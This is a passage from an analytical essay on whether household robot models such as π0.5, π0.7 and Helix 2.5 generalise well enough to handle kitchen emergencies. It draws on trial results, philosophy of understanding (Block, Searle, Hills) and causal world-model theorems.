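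In another test, the robot had to pick up a requested object from a kitchen counter and put it in a drawer or sink. Performance again improved with more training locations, but faster for new examples of familiar categories than for categories missing from the training data. We should expect this on the graded view. It is also a reason for caution about emergencies, because it suggests that training in each new home helps less the more a situation differs from what the robot has practised.

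The most realistic trials took place in three real homes, with ten attempts at each task. A person gave one instruction, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the robot chose its own steps for the next two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report that the robot succeeded consistently, and that its results in the mock homes were representative of those in the real ones. Their scores measure progress through a task, so a robot that gets half the dishes into the sink earns about 50%.

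The paper reports that unfamiliar drawer handles caused persistent trouble and that the robot's arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. The planning step was also easily diverted from the task, and the robot might open and close the same drawer several times while putting things away. This resembles the behaviour of the wasp that keeps rechecking its burrow.

These experiments make it unlikely that π0.5 simply memorised its training homes, but they don't rule out that it relied on something all 104 locations had in common. Perturbation tests, which change one feature of a familiar task at a time, are a better way to test for this.

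### Which kinds of variety matter

Physical Intelligence also trained versions of π0.5 with one source of data left out and measured how often each version reached for the object a person had named.

| Training data | Familiar categories | Unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 80% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% |
| Without fixed robot arms in other homes | 66% | 33% |

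The full model unexpectedly did better with unfamiliar categories than with familiar ones, so differences of a few points in this table probably don't mean much. But the fall from 94% to 33% is too large to dismiss. The data missing from that version came from robot arms fixed to surfaces in many homes. These arms have a different body from the mobile robots, but they are light enough to carry from house to house, so the company could collect data in a wider range of homes. Experience of many homes evidently helped the mobile robots even though other machines had gathered it.

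The web data made no difference with familiar categories but helped with unfamiliar ones. Black and colleagues suggest that this is because pictures and captions from the web cover such a wide range of physical objects. The result slightly supports the builders' hopes about fires, because something the model had learned from captions affected where an arm went. But a person had named the object, whereas a fire would have to influence the robot's movements without anybody mentioning it.

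Tests of π0.5's planning step are less encouraging for this view. The researchers replaced the system's own planner with GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, and gave it a description of the task and a list of the most common subtasks to choose from. GPT-4 had far broader knowledge than any robot dataset provides, but it performed worst of all the planners they tried. It is an old model, and a current one might do much better. Still, the result shows that a planner can have broad knowledge of the world and be poor at choosing what a robot should do next.

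A small amount of the right experience had a large effect. In some sessions, people had steered the robot through chores by telling it which subtask to do next. These sessions made up only about 11% of the planning examples from mobile robots, yet the robot performed significantly worse without them. With them, π0.5's planner outperformed a human expert who chose the subtasks. If planning for unexpected events is similar, robots may need only a modest number of cases in which somebody showed them how to change plans, rather than examples of thousands of fires.

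### The air fryer and the shirt

Handling new homes is the easiest part of the builders' claim. Their prediction about emergencies depends more on whether a robot can combine things it has learned separately, and Ai and colleagues designed several tests of π0.7 to examine this.

The simplest tests were short tasks for which the researchers had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. π0.7 could do these when asked. To find out whether variety was responsible, the researchers trained one version without the 20% of the robot data with the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%, leaving both with the same amount of data. The version without the most diverse data did significantly worse on the unseen tasks. This is probably the cleanest evidence that a variety of tasks,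 and not just a large number of recordings, helps robots do new things.

More data can also do harm. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by the speed and quality of the folding, and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the whole set. When the training included labels for speed, quality and mistakes, more data helped, even though the extra recordings were worse. Without the labels, more data could make the robot worse at folding. A policy that imitates careful and careless folding without distinguishing them tends to fold at a standard between the two. Varied experience helped π0.7 partly because people had labelled which experience was worth imitating.

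In the best-known test, the robot had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. According to Ai and colleagues, simply asking it to do so would not have worked, because the task has several stages and can take five minutes. Instead, a person coached the robot with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". With this help π0.7 did far better than earlier models, which could not follow the coaching well enough. The team then used the coaching sessions to train a planner to give the instructions. With the planner, the robot did the task about as well as it had with a human coach, and nobody had needed to steer its arms through the task at any stage.

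At first, a person planned the task and the robot carried out the movements. The training data from other sources included similar appliances, so the air fryer was a familiar kind of object in a new task. Learning a five-minute task from spoken steps is still impressive, and it resembles how one might teach a person. But it's weak evidence about how a robot would respond to a fire. The movements a pan fire calls for, such as backing away or turning off a knob, are mostly easy. The hard part is working out that they are needed, and the coach did that in the air fryer test.

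Folding a shirt on an unfamiliar robot is a purer case, because nobody coached π0.7 through it. Most of the folding data came from small, light arms. The test used two UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. The company had collected no laundry data with them. For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had steered robots for 375 hours on average but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7 in 80%. The operators scored slightly higher on partial progress, with 90.9% against 85.6%.

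How π0.7 folded the cloth is more revealing than its score. People folding with the small arms often approach the cloth at a tilt and press it against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits their shape and position better. A table of stored movements, like the one François Chollet uses to illustrate skill without intelligence, would have reproduced the tilt if it stored only shirt folding. However, the training data included other tasks on the large UR5e arms, such as putting a bag into a backpack, and π0.7 may have learned from these how those arms pick things up. If so, it combined a grip from those tasks with a sequence of folds from another set, which is what its builders mean by a new combination of known parts.

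Ai and colleagues accept that their robot may often be "remixing" skills from elsewhere in its data, and reply that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation. That seems right, and it would apply to people too. An adult who smothers a pan fire for the first time is also reusing a movement learned by putting lids on pans. What matters more is how different the skills can be before the robot fails to combine them. As a rough indication, π0.7 often succeeds in over 90% of attempts at familiar tasks, but in 60% to 80% when the task, or the pairing of task and robot, is new.

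### Thirty rented homes

Figure tested fewer kinds of novelty than Physical Intelligence but in many more homes, renting 30 in the San Francisco Bay Area to test Helix 2.5. The earlier Helix 02 had depended on data from the places where the robot would later work, according to Infobae. Helix 2.5 was trained on its three chores only outside the test homes.

The fullest count is in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a commentary by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which reports that the robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical model that had not first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour, completed 8.3% according to Леви and 9% according to most other accounts. All of these numbers come from Figure.

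Infobae describes strict rules. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each. To fold a towel, it had to bring the four corners within an inch of meeting, inside three minutes. Figure gave no partial credit and counted an attempt as a failure if a person stepped in for safety reasons. It used one fixed version of the model per task in all 30 homes. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that each attempt had its own starting arrangement, and that both models faced the same arrangements.

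Strict scoring makes the result look very different from the π0.5 scores. Suppose a robot has to collect 14 toys, and its chance of collecting each one is $q$, whatever happened to the others. It clears the room with probability $q^{14}$. For this to be 56%, $q$ must be about 0.96. Under a rule that gives credit for each toy, the same robot would score 96%. The same arithmetic applies to the comparison model. A 9% chance of clearing the room corresponds to about 84% per toy. The sixfold difference that Figure advertises could therefore come from cutting the errors per toy from 16% to 4%. That is a real improvement, and for an owner who wants a tidy room it matters a great deal, but it sounds less like the difference between a robot that can't do the job and one that can. (Figure's percentages cover all three chores, so this is only an illustration.)

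If the 420 attempts were independent, the 56% would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because an average of 14 attempts took place in each home, with the same furniture, but it is still far too small to explain the difference between 56% and 9%.

It is harder to say what caused the gap. The two models differed only in whether they had trained on Index, but Index brought both more data and more varied data. Figure's *Introducing Index* emphasises the variety, with 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in each 1,000 hours. The dataset is also very large. Леви reports that it grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or some 50,000 hours a day, compared with the 400 hours of mobile-robot data behind π0.5. Physical Intelligence's comparisons are better evidence that variety itself helps, because they held the amount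 of data constant, though Figure's result more strongly supports the claim that the benefits extend to a humanoid walking around strangers' living rooms.

It also suggests that robots can get much of their varied experience from people. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Index consists of video of human activity and that Helix 2.5 needed only half as much task-specific data as Helix 02. The company says it has measured a scaling law for this transfer from humans to robots, a regular relation between the scale of the training and the robot's performance. If the law holds up, progress on such chores would be more predictable.

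The same site describes a robot that failed to grasp the last toy, changed its angle and tried again without help. This persistence is useful in a living room, but its usefulness in a kitchen depends on whether the robot can tell when an object has merely slipped and when it should stop trying.

### How far this had spread by 2026

The trials that companies publish show only a selection of what robots can do, so a review of the whole field is a useful check. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) examined how reliably robots performed six household tasks and whether anyone had shown that each skill transferred to new places and objects. The review was published in February, before the results for π0.7 and Helix 2.5.

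Their main conclusion is that developers have rarely demonstrated such transfer, and that readers should not assume it without an explicit demonstration. They found two exceptions in the home, folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. One of Physical Intelligence's models had folded 50 new items in a new home. They rated both tasks as validated in the laboratory, the middle of their five categories. They rated cleaning a kitchen lower and cooking lowest, because nobody had shown a robot making a complete meal such as pasta or a salad, or learning a new recipe from a few examples.

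Reliability and breadth often appeared in different robots. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Physical Intelligence's robots, which handle a wider range of clothes, succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. On the graded view, a napkin-folding robot with a nearly perfect record could easily understand less than a humanoid that fails in 44% of its attempts in unfamiliar houses.

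Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot may find a new kitchen easier than a familiar one in which things are in an unusual state, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full or a plate with food dried hard on it. They found no tests of such variations. The burning pan is a more severe case of the same kind, because the room and the objects stay the same while the condition of one object calls for a different action. π0.7 has since made some progress in trials with unfamiliar appliances, which the review also listed as an open problem, but the effect of unusual states is still largely unknown.

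Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That number appears to come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark in which simulated robots attempt household activities in virtual homes. If so, it does not conflict with Figure's 56% success rate, because it covers long activities in a simulator, while Figure's rate covers three chores that the company chose and trained for.

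Long tasks also have high failure rates even when robots get most steps right. A robot that gets each of 20 steps right nine times out of ten will finish the whole task only 12% of the time. A robot with an 88% failure rate may therefore still be able to do a good deal of housework, but that rate suggests hardly anyone could leave it alone with a long list of jobs.

### New settings and old goals

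A sceptic can accept these results and still object that they concern the wrong kind of novelty. The trials cover four of the five kinds of novelty in a kitchen (new homes, objects, combinations and tasks) but leave out events that change the goal. The robots in Figure's 30 homes had to pick up toys, fold towels or make beds, and nothing happened during a successful attempt that made it better to stop. If understanding a kitchen includes knowing when the washing-up no longer matters, these trials don't test for that, and adding more homes wouldn't change this.

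The objection isn't quite right, because some of the trials of π0.7 changed the goal. Robots in the training data had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and Ai and colleagues instructed π0.7 to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. They also instructed it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when it had been trained only on the other direction. Earlier models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 managed them, although for the microwave task it needed a second model that generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Reversing the sorting on request takes more than running through a fixed routine.

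But in each case a person announced the new goal. A fire on the hob changes what the robot should do but not its instruction, so the robot would have to give less weight to the instruction and more to the hob. The trials with reversed tasks reward the opposite tendency, following the instruction even when everything in the scene suggests the usual routine.

Ai and colleagues note that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model that learns from it will often ignore the instruction, because it can predict the movements without it. They take the reversed tasks as evidence that π0.7 follows its instructions closely enough to resist this habit. In the same way, if the demonstrators in a dataset always carried out their instructions, a policy can predict their movements without checking for reasons to abandon the task. "Keep doing what you were told" is then a shortcut like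 expecting the dishwasher to be on the left of the sink, except that it holds in every home in the data. Adding a hundred more homes in which people finish their chores would not make it less reliable.

On the graded view, this suggests which kind of variety is missing. Robots would need examples in which people drop what they are doing for many different reasons: the sink overflows, a glass breaks, a toddler wanders in, the doorbell rings. The experiments with π0.5's planner give some hope that a small number of examples would help a lot. Coaching could also provide them with little effort, since a person only has to tell the robot what to do next. If the company coached the robot through pan fires specifically, Chollet would attribute the skill to that coaching rather than to an ability to generalise. It would be more interesting if a robot learned from overflowing sinks and broken glass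 to leave a chore when something more urgent came up, and then did so at its first fire.

Engineers could begin testing this without burning anything. They could take the versions of π0.5 that learned from 3 and from 104 locations, ask each to put the dishes in the sink, and leave the tap running with the plug in. Both versions would first need to be able to turn off a tap on request. If the 104-location version turned it off unprompted more often than the 3-location version, the builders would have their first evidence that ordinary variety affects a robot's choice of goals as well as its skill in pursuing them. If both versions kept stacking plates in the overflowing sink equally often, training in more homes would be unlikely to help with the fire.

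## The view that understanding depends on what the robot represents

Suppose the version of π0.5 that learned from 104 locations did turn off the tap, then dealt sensibly with broken glass, a wandering toddler and its first pan fire. Most people would take this as strong evidence that it understood kitchens. Some philosophers would accept it as evidence but say that such success can never be more than evidence. They think understanding depends on what happens inside the robot between the camera image and the movement, especially on whether it represents what causes what.

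If this view is right, one robot might respond well to every emergency without understanding any of them, and another might understand a fire but do nothing useful about it.

### A robot that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of the first sort in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It begins as a machine for conversation. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because there is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. It can keep up any conversation for an hour, but Block judged that it has "the intelligence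 of a toaster" and that the cleverness in its remarks belongs to its programmers.

Block then extends the idea to robots. A robot's sensory signals can be digitised finely enough not to affect its behaviour, and only a finite number of the resulting sequences can reach it in a given time. In principle, programmers could list them all and choose a sensible movement for each. If the camera frames showed a plate in the left gripper and flames above a pan, the listed movement would be to put down the plate. This robot would pass any emergency test.

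Block's argument allows for intelligent machines, even though people design them all. He says that designers who give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems have given it an intelligence of its own, much as parents do with a child. He objects to the look-up machine because somebody thought of each of its responses in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other.

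Whether the look-up robot generalises depends on what one counts as new. Observers would see it succeed in one apparently new situation after another, but its programmers foresaw them all. Chollet's account gives no credit for situations the developers prepared for, so on that account the robot doesn't generalise at all. Someone who thinks generalisation is enough for understanding can therefore accept Block's example, if they mean generalisation beyond what the developers foresaw. But they must then concede that nobody can tell from a robot's movements alone whether it generalises, because the movements don't show what its developers foresaw.

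No real robot works by storing a separate entry for each situation. A camera with only 100 dots, each black or white, can produce $2^{100}$ images, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and π0.7 has fewer than 5 billion adjustable numbers. It can't hold an entry for every situation, so when it copes with many different ones it must be reusing the same numbers. Those numbers could still encode crude shortcuts, such as reaching for anything white and round, which take up very little space.

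### Searle's room and the robot reply

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) argues that running any program, not just a look-up table, can't be enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, which he doesn't know, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program has nothing more than he has in the room.

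Searle's main target was Roger Schank's story programs, which used the scripts that Dennett criticised. A program with a script for restaurants could work out that a man who stormed out when his hamburger arrived burnt had not eaten it. A household robot seems a better candidate for understanding because it handles the hamburger itself. Searle calls this the robot reply, which holds that a computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs would understand what it is dealing with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the reply with causal theories of reference, on which a symbol stands for a thing partly because of its causal connections to that thing. For example, a pan in view activates the robot's internal code for pans, and that code guides the gripper towards the pan.

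Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he passes out drive its motors, but nobody has told him this. If a pan caught fire, the camera might send him symbols, and his reply might make the robot drop a lid on the pan. He would not know there was a fire, and he concludes that the robot would not know either.

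This last step is the weakest. The man is only one part of the robot, and a part can lack what the whole has. When critics said the same about the original room, Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that nothing in the system lay outside him. This answer is harder to give about the robot, because the camera, the motors and their connections to the pan stay outside the man however much he memorises, and the robot reply relies on those connections.

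Searle accepts that if a robot behaved like a person over a large range of situations, we would credit it with a mind "pending some reason not to". He would count finding out that it ran on a formal program as such a reason, whereas Block would say it depends on the program. Searle also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French stories less well than English ones, and German ones less well still. But he says programmed computers have no understanding at all. If he is right, neither a robot that smothers a fire nor one that goes on loading plates understands anything, so we can't use his argument to explain how they differ. For that we need a more modest notion of understanding, one that programmed robots can have in different degrees.

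### A robot that can't hold the lid

Suppose a robot detects a fire in a pan and its planning step outputs "cover the pan", but its gripper can't hold the lid. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do in principle, from performance, which is what they manage on a given occasion. The robot's failure looks like a failure of performance.

Block draws a similar distinction between dispositions and capacities. We describe a disposition by listing what a system does in response to each input. We describe a capacity by listing what the system would do in response to each input if it were in a given internal state. A paralysed person has no disposition to run from a fire, but has the capacity to act sensibly, because they would do so if their muscles worked. Engineers could test the robot for such a capacity by fitting a better hand and training the robot to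 use it on ordinary lids and pans, with no fires. If the robot then covered its first burning pan, the earlier failure came from the hand.

Enough repairs could excuse any failure, though. Even a robot that represents nothing about fire would cover the pan if someone changed enough of the numbers in its policy. So a repair must not add the information we are testing for. This allows replacing a camera or a hand, but rules out training on a hundred hours of staged fires. A robot that starts responding to fires after practising with overflowing sinks is a harder case. The practice may have taught it something new or helped it use something about fires that it already represented, and its behaviour would look the same either way.

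### Grasping why the pan is burning

Philosophers who write about understanding often focus on understanding why something is so. According to Alison Hills, this requires both a correct belief about the reason and a grasp of how the reason relates to what it explains. Someone with that grasp can explain the connection, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

Suppose a pan is burning because the oil got too hot. Someone who has heard this from a firefighter can repeat it. To understand it, on Hills's account, they must also be able to work out that the oil in the next pan will catch fire if its ring stays on full, or that there would have been no fire if somebody had turned the hob down. Working out what would happen if things were different requires a causal model, a representation of what causes what.

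Not everyone agrees that this is a special achievement. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, counts Hills among those who hold that understanding why can't be reduced to knowledge, and calls the issue one of the most debated in the philosophy of understanding. The debate probably matters little for robots, because both sides can agree that a robot that can't work out the effect of turning down the hob lacks something a good cook has.

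Even a robot that could work this out might not act on it. It might represent exactly why oil burns without that affecting whether it puts down the plate.

Hills's account helps explain why new situations are good evidence of understanding. People rarely have to work out what would happen if things were different when they follow a routine, but in a fire they have to do so immediately. Block's machine could have all of these answers in its list too, however, so some researchers look at how a system produces its answers.

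### Looking for that grasp inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside AI models. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and describe three levels of it. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal representation, called a feature, brings together the many appearances of a single thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links features in ways that reflect the facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorised facts. In a kitchen, these levels might correspond to having a concept of fire, representing that a particular pan is now burning, and having a general rule that connects heat, oil and flames.

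Their main example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. To find out whether the model used the feature, the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the altered model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

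Beckmann and Queloz discuss language models, but engineers could run the same checks on a robot's policy. The engineers would look for a feature that responds to flames on a hob, flames on a sofa and the word "fire", but not to an orange lamp. They would then increase that feature's activation in an ordinary kitchen and see whether the robot put down its plate. If it carried on loading, the robot would have some representation of fire that played no part in choosing its movements.

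Features form because they help a model make predictions. Beckmann and Queloz write that a model will never learn to tell two things apart if doing so never improves its predictions. A model often has to distinguish a fire from a lamp to predict text from the web, but not to predict the movements of people loading dishwashers in kitchens that never catch fire.

In one case of principled understanding, a model spent a long time apparently just memorising its training examples, then suddenly began to do well on examples it had never seen. Researchers call this grokking, and it usually comes with a fall in the complexity of the model's internal workings, as if a rule had replaced a long list. Beckmann and Queloz stress that memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts survive alongside the more advanced mechanisms in the same model, so the useful question is which mechanism handles a given task.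 A robot might use something like a principle to answer questions about pan fires, but a shortcut to choose its next movement.

Researchers still dispute how reliably the main tool for finding features picks out the ones a model uses. A tool that learns to read a model's internal numbers may also compute some of the information itself, which makes it unclear whether the representation is in the model or in the tool. Two theorems offer a way round these problems, because they concern what a policy must contain if it behaves well enough.

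### The toaster and the smoke alarm

In a hypothetical example, burnt toast causes 999 of every 1,000 smoke alarms a household robot deals with, and a fire causes the other. One robot silences every alarm. Another looks for a fire first, and wakes the household if it finds one. In routine use they score almost the same, 99.9% against 100%. The robot that silences everything may even get better reviews if owners dislike the extra minute of noise while the other one looks around.

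The difference appears when the cause changes:

| Change to the kitchen | Alarms caused by fire | Correct responses, silencing every alarm | Correct responses, looking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 100% |
| A better toaster, which burns toast nine times for every fire | 1 in 10 | 90% | 100% |
| No toaster | All | 0% | 100% |

The only change in the last row is that the family has thrown out the toaster. Fires are no more common than before, but the habit of silencing alarms, which used to be almost always right, is now always wrong.

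The robot that looks first may be following only a rule to wake people if there are flames and otherwise silence the alarm, rather than using a causal model of the kitchen. That rule works however often toast burns. Testers could close the kitchen door so that the robot has to decide from the sound alone. The right choice would then depend on how often each cause sets off the alarm. If the robot is told about each change of toaster and keeps choosing well, its policy must contain information about those frequencies in some form.

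### What coping with change implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this idea into a theorem. They represent a causal model as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For the alarm $A$, with arrows from burnt toast $T$ and fire $F$, this gives

$$P(T, F, A) = P(T)\,P(F)\,P(A \mid T, F)$$

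An intervention, written $\text{do}$, sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows that lead into it. If somebody presses the test button on the alarm,

$$P(T, F \mid \text{do}(A = 1)) = P(T)\,P(F)$$

so the noise is no evidence of toast or of fire. Had the alarm gone off by itself, it would have been evidence of one or the other. A robot that had learned only how often alarms and fires occur together could not tell these cases apart. Nor, in general, can anyone work out from such frequencies alone which way the arrows point.

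The theorem also needs a measure of how well the robot does. Let $U$ be its score, which depends on its decision and on the state of the kitchen. The regret $\delta$ of a policy $\pi$ is how far its expected score falls short of the score of the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Richens and Everitt consider changes to single variables that don't depend on the others, such as removing the toaster, and random mixtures of such changes. Suppose the robot is told which change has occurred and keeps its regret to at most $\delta$ under all of them. They prove that, for almost all decision problems in which the best policy depends on the surroundings, anyone who knows the scoring rule can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the robot's policy. The model covers everything that influences the score. Its probabilities are exact when the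 regret is zero, and their errors grow in proportion to the regret when it is small, though the model may miss some weak causal links. They also prove a converse, that a good causal model is enough to find a good policy after any such change.

The proof looks for the points at which the robot's decision switches. Suppose the kitchen door is closed, and the household considers silencing a real fire 99 times as bad as being woken by toast. The best policy wakes them whenever fires cause more than 1 in 100 alarms, so in the usual kitchen it silences the alarm. Now let $r$ be the share of the burnt toast that remains after a change of toaster. There are $999r$ toast alarms for every fire, and the best policy switches from silencing to waking when

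$$999r = 99, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 0.099$$

Someone who doesn't know how often the toast burns can now find out from the robot. They offer it better and better toasters and note where it switches. If it switches at 0.099, they divide 99 by that number and get about 1,000 toast alarms for every fire, which is right apart from rounding. If it switches at 0.2, the same division gives 495, so its policy reflects the wrong ratio. The algorithm recovers the remaining probabilities and the arrows by repeating this with other mixtures of changes.

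Richens and Everitt summarise the result under the heading "No competence without understanding", and by understanding they mean learning a causal model. They prove that the policy contains the same information as a causal model. Block's machine could meet that condition if its programmers had listed the best decision for every possible change, even though it would only look up entries. So either Block underrated his machine, or containing this information isn't enough for understanding. The second seems more likely to me, because the machine only needs to search a list that its programmers would have needed a causal model to write.

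The theorem is still useful for judging robots, because it shows that no robot can cope with every such change while having no information about causes. But it covers only decisions that don't alter the situation. It applies to deciding whether to believe an alarm, but not to putting a lid on a pan fire, because the lid changes the fire. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do alter the situation.

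### Robots with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that if a robot can pursue many different goals in surroundings that stay the same, a world model can be worked out from its choices. A world model is an estimate of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If it chooses well, its choice shows which of the two is likelier to succeed. Enough choices between carefully chosen pairs of goals let an observer work out the probabilities.

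Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ successive steps, the robot's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible robot. (Here $\delta$ is a failure rate, so it differs slightly from the regret above.) Then its policy determines a world model $\hat{P}$ whose errors satisfy

$$\left| \hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

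The bound tightens as the goals get longer and failures become rarer. It is uninformative for $n = 1$, and Richens and colleagues prove that a robot that only has to achieve immediate results can do so perfectly without a world model.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. For a robot with goals of up to 51 steps and a failure rate of 10%, if an action has some effect half the time, the error in the model's estimate of that probability is at most about 0.11, which is reasonably small. If leaving a pan on the hob starts a fire one time in 1,000, the error is at most about 0.007, which is nearly seven times the probability of the fire. The model could therefore give the fire a probability of zero and still be within the bound. To get the bound down to 0.001, the goals would need about 2,200 steps.

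Coping with new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with new surroundings. Suppose flames and smoke always appear at the same moment. A robot can plan around them without representing which produces the other, until something like a smoke machine makes smoke without flames. Richens and colleagues show that this difference holds generally. When π0.7 put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, it succeeded with new goals. Even a much longer list of such successes would be weaker evidence that it grasps causes than good decisions in kitchens where the causes had changed.

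In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the team recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the method can miss a good model if the agent plans badly with it. The agent's competence would then exceed its performance, and examining its internals might reveal knowledge that its choices did not. The team also says that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model, or what it knows in any deeper sense. That caution is sensible, because the term "world model" is already loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that even a policy that only outputs actions can be seen as containing a model of the world.

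The 2025 proof assumes the agent can observe the whole state of its surroundings, but a robot with its back to the hob cannot do this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a limited view.

### A cause that isn't in the model

The causal theorem concerns changes to variables already in the model. Richens and Everitt note that some changes don't fit this description, such as a change in the set of variables itself. An emergency may well introduce a new variable.

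Suppose a landlord replaces the smoke alarm with one that also detects carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that people can't see or smell. One night the boiler leaks the gas and the alarm sounds. The robot that silences every alarm silences this one. The robot that looks for a fire first, which had a perfect score in every row of the table, finds no flames and also silences the alarm, leaving the family asleep. Its model may be exactly right about toast, fires and the old alarm, but it doesn't include the boiler.

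If one adds carbon monoxide to the list of variables, the theorem implies that a robot which copes with changes in carbon monoxide has learned what the gas does. But coping is a premise of the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it from a robot trained on toast and fires. The converse, that a good model leads to good decisions, helps only with the variables that the model includes.

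A pan fire may raise the same problem for a robot that learned only from chores in kitchens where nothing burned, with fire as new to it as carbon monoxide. For a robot that learned about fire from the web, the pan fire may be a familiar variable with an unusual value. A person who searched the house and found no flames might still wake everyone, reasoning that something must have set off the alarm. A robot that did the same would save the family without representing carbon monoxide.

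## Why routine examples teach little about emergencies

Waking the family is a sensible response to an alarm with no visible cause, but recordings of ordinary chores give a robot little chance to learn it. They may contain no emergencies, and a single one would have almost no effect on training. Imitation learning also gives the robot habits that work well until something goes wrong.

### Recordings without a fire in them

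Suppose that pans catch fire once in every 100,000 hours of robot work. (The number is only for illustration.) If fires happen independently at a rate $\lambda$, the chance that $N$ hours of recordings contain none is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda N}$$

A 10,000-hour dataset contains 0.1 fires on average, so the chance that it contains none is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. The 400 hours of mobile-robot data used to train π0.5 have a 99.6% chance of containing no fires.

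Many other things can go wrong in a kitchen. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of emergency, each as rare as the pan fire. Together they happen once every 100 hours, so the 10,000-hour dataset should contain about 100 emergencies, of about 95 different kinds. The other 905 kinds are still missing, and the chance that the next emergency belongs to one of them is about 90%. With ten times as much data, the chance falls to 37%. In reality, some kinds are much rarer than others, and those would stay missing for far longer.

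A robot could meet emergencies fairly often, and nearly every one could still be new to it. The 95 kinds of emergency in its data would be useful mainly if it could learn something general from them, such as when to stop a chore.

### One fire among 3.6 million segments

Now suppose that the recordings do include one pan fire, which the operator puts out in 30 seconds. Ten thousand hours of work make 3.6 million ten-second segments, and the fire takes up three of them. Imitation learning averages the penalty over all of them, so if every segment has the same penalty, the fire's share of the total is

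$$\frac{3}{3{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.0000008$$

which is less than a millionth.

The penalty would be higher during the fire if the policy handled it badly. If the policy gave the operator's response a probability of 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6 in each of the three segments, which would add about 0.000004 to the average. The policy could offset this by raising the probability of a typical plate movement from 0.9 to 0.9000035. A tiny improvement in loading plates therefore improves the training objective as much as learning what to do about the fire.

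Collecting more of the same recordings doesn't make fires a larger share of the data, because a dataset ten times as large will have about ten times as many fires and ten times as many plates.

Engineers can give the fire more weight by showing it to the policy 1,000 times as often as anything else, which raises its share of the segments to about 0.08%. The policy may then learn that fire very well, but one fire in one kitchen doesn't show which features of the scene mattered. The policy might learn to reach for a lid whenever there is a blue pan on the left-hand ring.

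### How small mistakes add up

A robot can also get into trouble without any outside event. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether the robot can recover from them.

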